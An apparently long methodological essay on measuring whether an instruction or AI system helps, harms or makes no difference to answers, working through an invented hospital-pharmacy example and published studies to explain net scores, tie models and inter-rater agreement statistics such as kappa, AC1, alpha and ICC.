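An answer can also be harmful in an absolute sense, if it's likely to injure someone when ward staff act on it. An instructed answer that buries good advice under five caveats may be worse than the baseline without endangering anyone.

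Conversely, a dangerous answer can receive a "helped" verdict if the baseline answer is worse. Suppose the baseline answer recommends no extra clotting test for the warfarin patient, and the instructed answer recommends one in three weeks, which is far too late. A pharmacist would be right to prefer the second answer, but neither is safe to use on a ward.

An excellent answer with one fatal dose error is harder to score. A rater who judges overall quality may still prefer it because six good paragraphs outweigh one wrong number, which makes no sense if a nurse may act on that number. The organisers can set a veto, so that an answer with an error likely to cause serious injury loses to any answer without one. Harvey's legal test now has a similar rule, giving no credit to work that contains a material fabrication. If both answers contain such an error, the veto can't be used to rank them,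 and the organisers need to record the danger separately. A veto also does nothing about errors that the rater misses.

Asking the pharmacist to flag each dangerous answer solves most of this. In the illustrative study, suppose 3 of the 30 harmed verdicts concern instructed answers that the pharmacist also flags as dangerous, while the other 27 concern clutter or delay. Suppose also that 4 of the 98 helped verdicts concern dangerous instructed answers that beat even worse ones, and that none of the neutral verdicts concerns a dangerous answer. The instructed arm then has a harmed rate of 15% and a danger rate of 3.5%, and 4 of the 7 danger flags are on answers with helped verdicts.

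Assigning a flag also takes much less time than scoring each answer against a rubric. Yang and colleagues used attorney time worth roughly $242,000 at billing rates to collect both the rubric scores and the pairwise choices in JudgmentBench.

### Preference and harm in the contracts study

Salinas and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement. They invited all sixty professors who had taught from a particular contracts casebook in the previous four years, and sixteen took part. The group over-represented the highest-ranked law schools, so their preferences may not match those of contracts professors in general.

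Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, with ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical facts and policy. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others, spending no more than about three minutes on each and looking nothing up where possible. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM largely relies on the same model but could consult the casebook. The researchers told both to keep to the length of the professors' answers, usually 50 to 108 words.

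The researchers placed the answers on the left or right at random and allowed no ties. Some of the 2,918 pairs compared the two AI systems with each other. In pairs with one human and one AI answer, the professors chose Gemini's answer 75.92% of the time and NotebookLM's 74.75%, an average of 75.33%. All sixteen professors chose the AI answer more often than their colleagues', and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%. The AI advantage was similar across the four types of question.

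The baseline was a colleague's quick answer, which is a fair comparison for a student who would otherwise ask the professor in a corridor. The results are weak evidence of how the AI would compare with an answer a professor had researched for an hour.

The professors could flag one or both answers in a pair as harmful to learning. The flag rate was 3.53% for AI answers (95% interval 2.44% to 4.61%) and 12.06% for professors' answers (9.02% to 15.10%). Salinas and colleagues calculated the share of judges who flagged each answer, then averaged those shares, so a rate of 3.53% doesn't mean that 3.53% of the answers were harmful. Suppose ten judges read each of 200 answers and raise 70 flags, a rate of 3.5%. The flags could fall on 70 different answers, each flagged by one judge, or on seven answers flagged by all ten. A law school would want to withdraw the seven, while the 70 might reflect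 little more than differences in taste.

The professors' individual rates also varied widely, from 1.00% to 39.75%. If all sixteen count equally, the professor with the highest rate accounts for about 2.5 of the 12 points in the average. By this measure, the AI systems were much safer than the average professor but not safer than the best one.

Because the flag is independent of the choice, a professor could prefer an answer and also flag it. The harmful answer would then have a "helped" verdict. These cases need to be counted separately, because neither the win rate nor the flag rate shows how often they occur.

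#### Whether style explains the preference

Salinas and colleagues tested whether the professors were rewarding style by measuring seven features of each answer: length, organisation, nuance in reasoning, references to legal authorities, confidence of tone, clarity and teaching support. They calculated these from words and sentence structure, without assessing whether the answers stated the law correctly. They used the differences between the two answers in each pair to predict which one won.

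Length had the strongest association with winning. With the other features equal, an answer one standard deviation longer had about 1.9 times the odds of being the professor's choice. Higher scores for clarity and teaching support went with fewer wins, even though the instructions asked professors to consider clarity and usefulness for teaching. The clarity score was a readability formula, and the teaching score partly counted question marks, so neither closely measures what a professor means by those words. The other four features had no clear association.

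Salinas and colleagues next sorted the pairs into ten groups by the AI answer's predicted chance of winning. The AI won more often than predicted in every group, and the gap was largest where its style should have helped it least. The measured features therefore explain only part of the preference.

Salinas and colleagues infer that the content of the answers probably accounts for at least some of the rest. That is plausible, but the test can't separate content from unmeasured features of style, such as rhythm or a familiar opening. The effect of length is as hard to interpret here as in JudgmentBench, which ran a stronger test by reversing the lengths.

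### Four kinds of neutral

"No material difference" can describe at least four situations, and the pharmacy should respond to each of them differently.

The two answers may be practically the same because the instruction changed a few words but not the advice. If most neutral verdicts are like this, the instruction is harmless but pointless on those questions.

Two answers may be equally good in different ways. For example, one explains how fluconazole interacts with warfarin through liver enzymes, and the other gives a timetable for clotting tests. A pharmacist would be happy to send either, but a doctor with a particular need might want a specific one. In that case, the hospital could offer both or combine them.

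An answer's gains may offset its losses. For example, the instructed answer might add the missing clotting test but drop the warning about bleeding, and the pharmacist might judge it neither better nor worse overall. This is the most useful kind of neutral verdict to identify, because someone could rewrite the instruction to keep the gain and avoid the loss.

The pharmacist may also choose "neutral" because they can't tell whether the output helped or harmed, perhaps because the question concerns a children's cancer drug they have never used. This is a missing judgement, and counting it as a tie lowers both the helped and harmed rates. If 24 of the 72 neutral verdicts were like this, leaving them out would raise the helped rate from 49% to 56% and the harmed rate from 15% to 17%.

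A follow-up question with these four options would take a few seconds and apply to only about a third of the pairs. The rater's written reason can supply the same information if the organisers ask for one on neutral pairs too. Otherwise, raters may skip the reason on those pairs because they feel they have nothing to explain.

Gains and losses can also cancel out across a whole study. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of presenting an AI fact-checking assistant to human raters, on examples where the AI was unsure. Some presentations helped most when the assistant was right but harmed most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not rise. Another raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right and made no difference when it was wrong. The first result would look like "no effect" in a summary, but the assistant needed a better presentation, which the second result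 suggests was possible.

### What a net score hides

Evaluators usually reduce the three percentages to a net score by subtracting the harmed rate from the helped rate. An instruction with 60% helped, 30% neutral and 10% harmed has a net score of +50, and so does one with 50% helped, 50% neutral and none harmed. On 1,000 ward questions, the first would produce 100 answers that a pharmacist judges worse than before, and the second would produce none.

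For a net score D, written as a proportion, the harmed rate can be anything from zero to

(1 − D) / 2

With a net score of +50, the harmed rate can be at most 25%. The illustrative study has a net score of +34, which on its own is compatible with a harmed rate of up to 33%.

A forced choice has the same limitation, because it produces little more than a net score. If raters split evenly on pairs they would have called neutral, the net score is twice the win rate minus one, so the professors' 75.33% corresponds to a net score of about +51. Salinas and colleagues told the professors to go with a slight preference even when it felt like a coin toss, so some of their choices probably were coin tosses. If none were, the AI answer was worse in nearly 25% of pairs. If 36% were, as in the pharmacy, the split would be about 57% better, 36% equal and 7% worse.

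Whether the difference matters depends on how bad a loss is compared with a gain. If each harmed answer costs w times what a helped answer gains, the change is worthwhile when

w < helped rate / harmed rate

The limit is 6 for the 60/30/10 instruction and about 3.3 (49/15) for the pharmacy's. The 50/50/0 instruction has no limit. A director who thinks one worse answer about an anticoagulant outweighs five slightly better ones should reject the pharmacy's instruction, at least for anticoagulants, despite its clearly positive net score.

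*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) reports both parts of a net score. It had AI models act as teachers who interrupt a student's reasoning. With the standard form of intervention, 25.5% of answers went from wrong to right and 5.4% went from right to wrong, a net gain of about 20 points. The teachers spoiled roughly one answer for every five they corrected. They did more good and less harm when they could see the full reasoning and knew whether the answer was correct, which suggests that many of the harmful interventions interrupted students who were already right.

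Averages over different kinds of task can hide even more. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of human raters scored 62.5% without AI assistance and 61.7% when an assistant offered them a ranked list of answers. Their accuracy rose by more than 30 points on one task and fell by 26.3 points on another, so a neutral verdict based on the average would miss both changes. On a test of plans for AI agents, they judged safe plans more accurately with help but correctly judged only 81.2% of the detailed unsafe plans, down from 89.7% without it. That drop would matter far more than the average to anyone using the committees to catch unsafe plans. According to the paper, these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of the change.

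### Skills that made agents worse

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of whether skills help AI agents. Agents attempted the same tasks with and without skills that people had selected for them. Scripts, rather than practitioners or an AI judge, marked each result as a pass or a fail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since released an updated version with more tasks and newer models.

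| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks evaluated | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and agent software | 7 | 18 |
| Average pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Average pass rate with skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Gain in percentage points | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| Tasks with a lower pass rate | 16 | 13 |
| Largest drop in percentage points | 39.3 | 7.4 |

Skills raised the average pass rate of every combination of model and software in both versions, but they lowered the pass rate on some tasks. A buyer who compared only the averages would miss those losses. In the first version, the largest gain on a single task was 85.7 points and the largest loss was 39.3.

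Some of the losses may be noise. The plan for the current version was to run each task three times for each of the 18 combinations, both with and without skills, which makes 54 runs per task in each condition. A drop of 7.4 points is a difference of four runs in 54. If the true pass rate were 50% in both conditions, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 10 points, so even the largest drop could easily be luck. In the first version, with five runs for each of seven combinations, the standard error would be about 12 points. The 39.3-point drop is more than three times that, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

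SkillsBench counts any drop as negative. With a threshold of 10 points, the current version would have no harmed tasks and the first would have at least four. The fall from 16 harmed tasks to 13 doesn't show that skills have become safer, because the tasks also changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current set with an earlier one of 86 tasks and found 79 in common, some with changed instructions, skills or environments.

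Li and colleagues also compared pairs of runs to see how skills did damage. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure. Others displaced a better method the agent would have used anyway, or directed it to a tool it couldn't fix when something went wrong. The common fault was that they gave a single "correct" procedure without stating when not to use it. The pharmacy's instruction to refer doctors to a specialist "when sensible" at least sets some limit, but the model has to decide what is sensible.

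SkillsBench is less informative about neutral results. The organisers of the current version rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference with and without skills, because such tasks carry little signal for comparing skills. This removes many of the cases in which a skill would do nothing, so the average gain on ordinary work could be smaller than the benchmark's. Similarly, if the pharmacy discarded questions on which its two arms gave similar answers, it could not conclude from the rest that the instruction usually matters.

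### Better, same or worse in medicine

Doctors have long asked patients a similar three-way question. In a global rating of change, a patient says whether they are better, about the same or worse than at an earlier visit, and usually by how much. Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989) used such ratings to work out the smallest change on a questionnaire that matters to patients with chronic heart or lung disease. They chose about half a point per question on a seven-point scale, because that was how far scores had moved among patients who reported a small change.

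The pharmacy could set its threshold in the same way. If the pharmacists also scored each answer separately from one to seven, the organisers could see how large a gap in scores a pharmacist usually needs before they stop saying "no material difference". That would show whether two pharmacists differ in their thresholds or in their opinions of the answers.

Norman, Stratford and Regehr (1997) criticised the use of these retrospective ratings to judge how well questionnaires detect change. One problem with the ratings is that patients have to remember how they felt months ago. Someone who feels well today may conclude that they must have improved. There is a simple check for this. If scores before and after treatment have the same spread and a correlation of r, a true measure of change should correlate with

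the later score: +√((1 − r) / 2)
the earlier score: −√((1 − r) / 2)

When r is 0.5, these are +0.5 and −0.5. A rating that correlates strongly with the later score but hardly at all with the earlier one mostly measures how the patient feels now.

A blind pair avoids the memory problem because both answers are in front of the rater. But the rater can still neglect one of them, for example by reading one answer closely, finding an irritating phrase and choosing the other without much thought. The same check works here if the pharmacy has a separate score for each answer. The chance of a "helped" verdict should rise with the instructed answer's score and fall about equally with the baseline answer's score.

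### Davidson's model for ties

Salinas and colleagues ranked their professors and AI systems with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired choices without ties. It gives each competitor a strength. If the instructed arm has strength a and the baseline arm strength b, the instructed arm wins with probability a / (a + b). In 1970 the statistician Davidson extended this model to allow ties:

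P(helped) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))
P(neutral) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))
P(harmed) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The parameter ν measures how readily raters declare a tie. At ν = 0 there are no ties, and the model becomes Bradley–Terry again. For the illustrative study's 49% helped, 36% neutral and 15% harmed,

a / b = 49 / 15 = 3.27
ν = 36 / √(49 × 15) = 1.33

The odds of helped against harmed are 3.27 to 1. If the two arms were equally strong, a ν of 1.33 would produce neutral verdicts in 40% of pairs, since that share is ν / (2 + ν).

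The model helps compare raters with different thresholds. Suppose a stricter pharmacist has the same relative preference between the arms but a ν of 4. The model predicts about 28% helped, 63% neutral and 9% harmed. The net score falls from +34 to about +20, while the odds stay at 3.27. A director looking only at net scores would wrongly think the second pharmacist was less impressed by the instruction.

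This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a greater readiness to declare ties reduces helped and harmed verdicts in the same proportion, as it does in Davidson's model. Thurstone's model, with normally distributed differences in perceived quality and a fixed threshold on each side of zero, can also reproduce the 49/36/15 split. But doubling its threshold gives about 29% helped, 65% neutral and 6% harmed, which raises the odds of helped to harmed to nearly 5. Harmed verdicts fall by a larger proportion than helped ones because the average difference is positive.

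Data from one comparison can't show which model is better. Two of the three percentages determine the third, and Davidson's model has two adjustable quantities, a/b and ν, so it fits any result exactly unless one of the percentages is zero. With a result of 50/50/0, the estimated odds are infinite, which mainly means that the study was too small to find a loss. The pharmacy could test the models by giving the same pairs to several pharmacists with different thresholds and checking whether the odds stay constant as the share of neutral verdicts rises. Both models treat every neutral verdict as the same kind of tie, so they don't distinguish identical answers from answers whose gains and losses cancel.

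## How often practitioners disagree about the same pair

The director can now see how much harm the pharmacists reported and what they meant by it, but not whether they objected to the same answers. To find out, the organisers line up the two verdicts on each of the 100 pairs. In the illustrative study, the first pharmacist's verdicts are in the rows and the second's in the columns:

| | Helped | Neutral | Harmed | Total |
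|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 36 | 10 | 2 | 48 |
| Neutral | 12 | 20 | 4 | 36 |
| Harmed | 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 50 | 36 | 14 | 100 |

The totals are almost identical, but the pharmacists gave different verdicts on 36 pairs. In 32 of these, one pharmacist saw a material difference and the other didn't. In the remaining four, one said the instruction had helped and the other said it had harmed.

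The 32 milder disagreements seem to have arisen because the pharmacists found material differences in different pairs. Neither appears to have been stricter than the other, since each called 36 pairs neutral.

### Agreement beyond chance

The pharmacists agreed on 36 + 20 + 8 = 64 pairs, or 64%. Some of that could be luck. Suppose both had handed out their verdicts without reading anything, while keeping the same totals. They would have agreed on

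0.48 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.36 + 0.16 × 0.14 = 0.392

or 39.2% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for this, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters filled:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.64 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392) = 0.41

Kappa estimates chance agreement as how often two raters would agree if they assigned verdicts at random but each kept the same total for each verdict. It also weights all disagreements equally, so the four reversals count no more than four disagreements between adjacent verdicts.

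Weighted kappa removes that second assumption. Linear weights give half credit for a near miss and none for a reversal, as does the formula that gave GDPval's experts their 71%. Observed agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80 and chance agreement to 0.622, so

weighted κ = (0.80 − 0.622) / (1 − 0.622) = 0.47

Linear weights treat the step from helped to neutral as equal to the step from neutral to harmed, which a hospital worried mainly about harm might not accept. Quadratic weights, also common, give three-quarters of a point for verdicts one step apart and raise the result to 0.54.

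Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses a different idea of luck. It supposes that raters guess only on hard cases, and that cases are mostly easy when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If πₖ is the average share of verdict k and there are K possible verdicts,

chance = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

With shares of 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15, chance agreement is 0.304, and

AC1 = (0.64 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304) = 0.48

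The choice of coefficient makes only a modest difference here because the verdicts are fairly well spread. Sampling error matters more, since with 100 pairs the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.25 to 0.56. Researchers often describe kappa values with labels from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". The pharmacists' interval covers most of both ranges, and the cut-offs are only conventions.

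### Agreement on each verdict

A single coefficient can hide a verdict on which raters hardly ever agree. Agreement on one particular verdict is

2 × pairs where both gave it / (first rater's total + second rater's total)

When one pharmacist gave a verdict of helped, the other gave the same verdict on that pair 73% of the time (72 of 98 verdicts). The figure was 56% for neutral (40 of 72) and 53% for harmed (16 of 30).

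That makes harmed look like the least reliable verdict, but it is also the rarest, so luck produces less agreement on it. One way to allow for this is to calculate kappa for each verdict against the other two combined:

| Verdict | Agreement on it | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 73% | 49% | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 56% | 36% | 0.31 |
| Harmed | 53% | 15% | 0.45 |

By this measure, the pharmacists recognised harm about as consistently as benefit. They were less consistent about neutral, perhaps because it covers several different situations. The figure for harmed is imprecise because it is based on only 22 pairs, and the true agreement could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

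The harm rate depends on whether one pharmacist's verdict of "harmed" is enough or both must agree. Both pharmacists said harmed for 8% of pairs, and at least one did for 8 + 6 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 22%. The 15% in the summary is the average of their separate rates. On 1,000 ward questions, the director should expect 80 answers that both pharmacists would call worse than before, and 220 that at least one would.

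Which rule to use depends on the purpose. A hospital looking for answers to inspect should take the 22%, because missing a dangerous answer is worse than rechecking a safe one. A hospital that wants clear examples for rewriting the instruction could start with the 8%. Neither rule allows a fair comparison between panels of different sizes. With ten pharmacists, the share of pairs that at least one calls harmed would almost certainly go up and the share that all ten call harmed would go down, even if the answers were the same.

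### High agreement with a low kappa

The coefficients can differ far more than they do for the pharmacists. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the Carnegie Mellon team of Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge peer reviews point by point. A second scientist judged the reviews of 27 of the 82 papers, which gave the team two opinions on 908 criticisms. Each scientist first decided whether a criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of each correct criticism on three levels, and for those with at least some significance, they said whether the evidence was sufficient. The scientists had no joint training or calibration session.

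| Question | Criticisms | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By the usual labels, agreement on correctness was "fair" according to kappa and "almost perfect" according to AC1. The two statistics differ this much because both scientists called most of the criticisms correct. The 743 criticisms with two significance ratings must be the ones they both called correct. They agreed on about 779 in all, so they both called about 36 incorrect and disagreed on the other 129 or so.

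The scientists therefore answered "correct" about 89% of the time. Two people who did that at random would agree on

0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80

of the criticisms, which leaves only 20 points of room above chance. The scientists filled less than 6 of them, hence the kappa of 0.28. AC1 sets chance agreement at 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.20, so the same 85.8% looks excellent. Researchers call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which deals with extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, traces it to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. When one category dominates, small changes in the ratings can also swing kappa widely, even below zero.

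Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as their main measure for this reason. It is a defensible choice, but "almost perfect" is too generous for some uses. From the counts, agreement on the verdict "correct" was 92%, while agreement on "incorrect" was

2 × 36 / (2 × 36 + 129) = 36%

If one scientist thought a criticism was wrong, the other usually didn't. They probably agreed even less often when one thought the evidence was insufficient. A kappa of 0.12 implies that both found the evidence insufficient for only about eight criticisms and disagreed about 70, assuming that they gave that answer equally often. An editor can rely on these judgements to learn whether most criticisms are sound, but should not rely on a single scientist to find the unsound ones.

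If the organisers merge helped and neutral, so that the only question is whether the instruction harmed, the pharmacists agree on 86% of pairs and their AC1 is 0.81, nearly the same as the scientists' figures on correctness. But the pharmacists' kappa is 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the scientists, and they agreed on 53% of the rarer verdicts, compared with 36%. The scientists' low kappa therefore reflects a real weakness in their agreement, which raw agreement and AC1 don't show.

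An extreme case appears in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks harms from AI through social media commentary. In some subsets, one annotator put every item in the dominant category, which always produces a kappa of exactly 0.000. If one rater approves everything and the other approves 95%, they agree on 95% of items, but chance agreement is also 95%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* treats the low kappas as an artefact of the skew and relies on raw agreement and AC1. That is fair for judging whether the items were mostly good. But a kappa of zero is about right as evidence of whether the annotators could tell good items from bad ones, because someone who approves everything has not shown that ability.

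A high share of approvals can also inflate AC1. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics checked 40 data analyses for major methodological errors, three reviewers to each. They did not know that an AI agent had produced the analyses. On average they passed 69%, and their mean AC1 was 0.30. If the reviewers all passed similar shares, an AC1 of 0.30 corresponds to raw agreement of about 60% and a kappa of only about 0.06.

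The majority votes tell the same story. At least two of the three reviewers passed 78% of the analyses. Three reviewers who each passed 69% at random would produce a majority for

0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31 = 77%

Forty analyses are too few to show that the reviewers' agreement was that close to chance. But a reader who saw only the AC1 of 0.30 would probably think they agreed a good deal more.

### More raters and missing scores

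Cohen's kappa is designed for two raters who have both scored every item. Larger studies rarely meet that condition, because raters skip questions outside their field, drop out partway or divide the work.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of raters and with gaps in the scores:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

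Observed disagreement is the average distance between scores for the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between any two scores in the whole set. The analyst chooses how to measure distance. Treating any two different verdicts as equally far apart gives the pharmacists an alpha of 0.41, the same as their kappa. Scoring harmed, neutral and helped as −1, 0 and 1 and squaring the differences gives an alpha of 0.54.

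Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used alpha for a large set of harm ratings. They sent 726 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers to eight models, two generations from each of four developers. Annotators then rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them. There were 17 annotators for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. Annotators who had also written prompts did not rate the answers to their own, so some scores are missing by design. They were trained annotators and not practitioners, so their figures say little about how much pharmacists would agree. They do show how much the choice of measure matters:

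| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. The annotators' ratings of Pixtral 12B had the lowest exact agreement and AC2, but a far higher alpha than their ratings of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

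Alpha measures disagreement relative to the range of ratings. Ratings of Pixtral's answers covered the whole scale, and although annotators seldom chose the same number, they broadly agreed on which answers were worse. GPT-5's answers received the lowest harm rating 73% of the time. Ford and colleagues report that most disagreements about GPT-5 were by one step, but even small disagreements are large relative to such a narrow range.

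A narrow range doesn't fully explain this, however. GPT-4o's answers received the lowest rating even more often (81%), yet alpha was still 0.94. The annotators probably agreed easily on which few of its answers were seriously harmful.

#### The intraclass correlation

For scores on a numerical scale, medical researchers usually prefer the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In the form that suits this purpose, it is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

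ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

The variance between raters reflects differences in how strict they are. An ordinary correlation ignores this variance, so two raters can correlate perfectly even if one always scores one point lower than the other. Their ICC would be lower because they never give the same score.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, used the ICC in a study with an incomplete design. An AI system and practising audiologists each held text consultations with the same simulated patients in 58 cases. Each of the 116 transcripts went to two of four audiologists, who scored it blind. Some of these four had also held consultations, which was not ideal, but the organisers made sure that nobody scored their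 own. Because no pair of raters scored every transcript, Li and colleagues calculated an ICC for each of the six possible pairs and combined the results.

The combined ICC for the overall score was 0.57 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of two. The second figure follows from the first, since the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

or 2 × 0.57 / 1.57 = 0.73. The raters had practised together on three cases beforehand, which may have helped.

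All four raters scored the AI higher on average, and when the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI did better in 107 of 115 comparisons. They disagreed much more about the size of its lead, which ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points on a five-point scale. The rater with the largest gap scored only Chinese-language cases, and leaving that rater out cut the AI's lead in those cases from 1.75 to about 1.3 points. Li and colleagues could not tell whether this rater was unusually harsh on the human audiologists or, as a native speaker, noticed faults that the others missed.

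Agreement was much lower in a blinded study of advice for people who wear continuous glucose monitors. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior UK diabetes clinicians wrote answers to patients' questions, then rated one another's answers and those of a system built on GPT-5.1. Three clinicians rated each of 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

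| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Clarity | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Personalisation | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Actionability | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Empathy | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The clinicians agreed least on accuracy and guidelines, where one would hope specialists agree most. They may have had different views about what was accurate. Or nearly all the answers may have been accurate enough, in which case the ICC would be low however good the raters were, because the answers differed so little in accuracy. Kappa is low for a similar reason when one verdict dominates.

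Much of the overall figure of 0.27 also comes from the difference between the two sources. The AI's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58, and this gap counts as a real difference between items in the ICC. The ICC was 0.15 among the AI's answers alone and 0.05 among the clinicians', though the difference between these two could be due to chance. So the panel could see a difference between AI and human answers, but one clinician's score was almost no guide to whether a particular human answer was better than another.

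The average can be clear even when agreement on single answers is low, because individual errors tend to cancel. From 864 ratings, Guo and colleagues estimated the AI's lead at 0.78 points, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.87. But their model allows only for some clinicians being stricter overall than others, not for some favouring the AI more than others, as the audiologists did. With only six clinicians, the interval is probably too narrow as a guide to what another panel would find.

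The formula for averaging also gives the number of raters a study needs for reliable scores on single items. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about three audiologists. It would take about 11 diabetes clinicians for overall quality and 42 for clinical accuracy, if the accuracy figure is right. A panel of 42 would be impractical for most purposes. It would be better to give raters more precise instructions or use answers that differ more in accuracy.

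### Comparing one study with another

Agreement figures from different studies may not be a sound basis for ranking the professions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. They reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to people who showed signs of psychosis, thoughts of suicide or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

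| Source | What raters judged | Scale | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative study | Effect of the instruction | Three verdicts | 2 pharmacists | 64%, kappa 0.41, AC1 0.48 |
| OpenAI | Responses in sensitive conversations | Desirable or not | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 71% to 77% |
| Kim and colleagues | Correctness of criticisms | Yes or no | 2 scientists per criticism | 85.8%, kappa 0.28, AC1 0.82 |
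| *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* | Data analyses | Pass or fail | 3 statistical reviewers per analysis | AC1 0.30 |
| Guo and colleagues | Advice on glucose data | 1 to 5, average of six qualities | 3 diabetes clinicians per answer | ICC 0.27 |
| Li and colleagues | Audiology consultations | Five-point composite | 2 audiologists per consultation | ICC 0.57 |
| Ford and colleagues | Harm in answers from eight models | 1 to 5 | Trained annotators | 46% to 79%, alpha 0.28 to 0.94 |

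The percentages in the last column can't be ranked because the raters had different numbers of options. The invented pharmacists agreed on 64% of pairs with three options, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed on at least 71% with two. If the pharmacists' same verdicts are regrouped into two options, their agreement rises to 74% when neutral is merged with harmed, about level with the clinicians, and to 86% when neutral is merged with helped, above them.

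Even two percentages from yes-or-no questions may not be comparable, because the same percentage can represent very different amounts of agreement beyond chance. At 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa would be 0.48 if the clinicians found half of the responses desirable, but 0.19 if they found 80% desirable. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but gives no coefficient corrected for chance. It also chose difficult conversations, on which experts would probably disagree more than usual.

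Coefficients corrected for chance have the same problem in a milder form. In *TADDLE* (2026), a paper on detecting poor peer reviews written by AI, two annotators scored 90 reviews from one to five. Kappa was 0.73 with quadratic weights and 0.56 with linear ones. With the scores grouped as low (1 to 3) or high (4 or 5), raw agreement was 84.4% and unweighted kappa was 0.64. The two weighted kappas come from the same 90 pairs of scores, yet the gap between them is larger than many of the gaps between studies that a reader might attribute to profession or training.

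A fair comparison needs the same scale, the same coefficient and a similar mix of easy and hard items. If the pharmacy publishes the nine counts in its table, others can calculate whichever coefficient they need. With more than two raters, it would have to publish each rater's verdict on every pair, using code numbers instead of names.

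## What happens when the model answers again

The two pharmacists disagreed about a fixed set of 200 answers, but the model writes a new answer each time a doctor on the wards asks. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. An early draw can change everything after it, so a new answer may include or omit the one sentence that decides the verdict.

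Suppose the baseline model recommends a clotting test for the warfarin patient in 80% of its answers and the instructed model does so in 90%, and the pharmacist cares about nothing else. One answer from each arm then gives

helped: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%
harmed: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%
neutral: 74%

The instruction improves the answers to this question, yet a single generation will usually show no difference and will sometimes show harm.

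Real models vary at least this much. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models folders of public-service records and mostly vague instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 ran 15 times with the same records and the prompt "Do what you want." It wrote files that agreed with the records in ten runs and a file that contradicted them in two. Someone who looked at only one run could have concluded either that the model's files agree with the records or that they contradict them.

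### Three kinds of repeat

The pharmacy can give the same pair to a new rater, which is how it found the 36 disagreements between its pharmacists. If it gives the same pair to the same rater some weeks later, a changed verdict is intra-rater disagreement, because the text is the same. If it has both arms answer the probe again and gives the new pair to the same rater, a changed verdict is inter-generation disagreement.

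When the model answers again, a verdict can change because the new answer differs in quality from the old one or because the pharmacist is judging differently that day. Suppose the first pharmacist changes 34 of 100 verdicts. The director can't tell from this alone whether the new answers or the pharmacist's judgment caused the changes. So the pharmacist also rescores the original pairs a month later, and changes 20 of the original verdicts.

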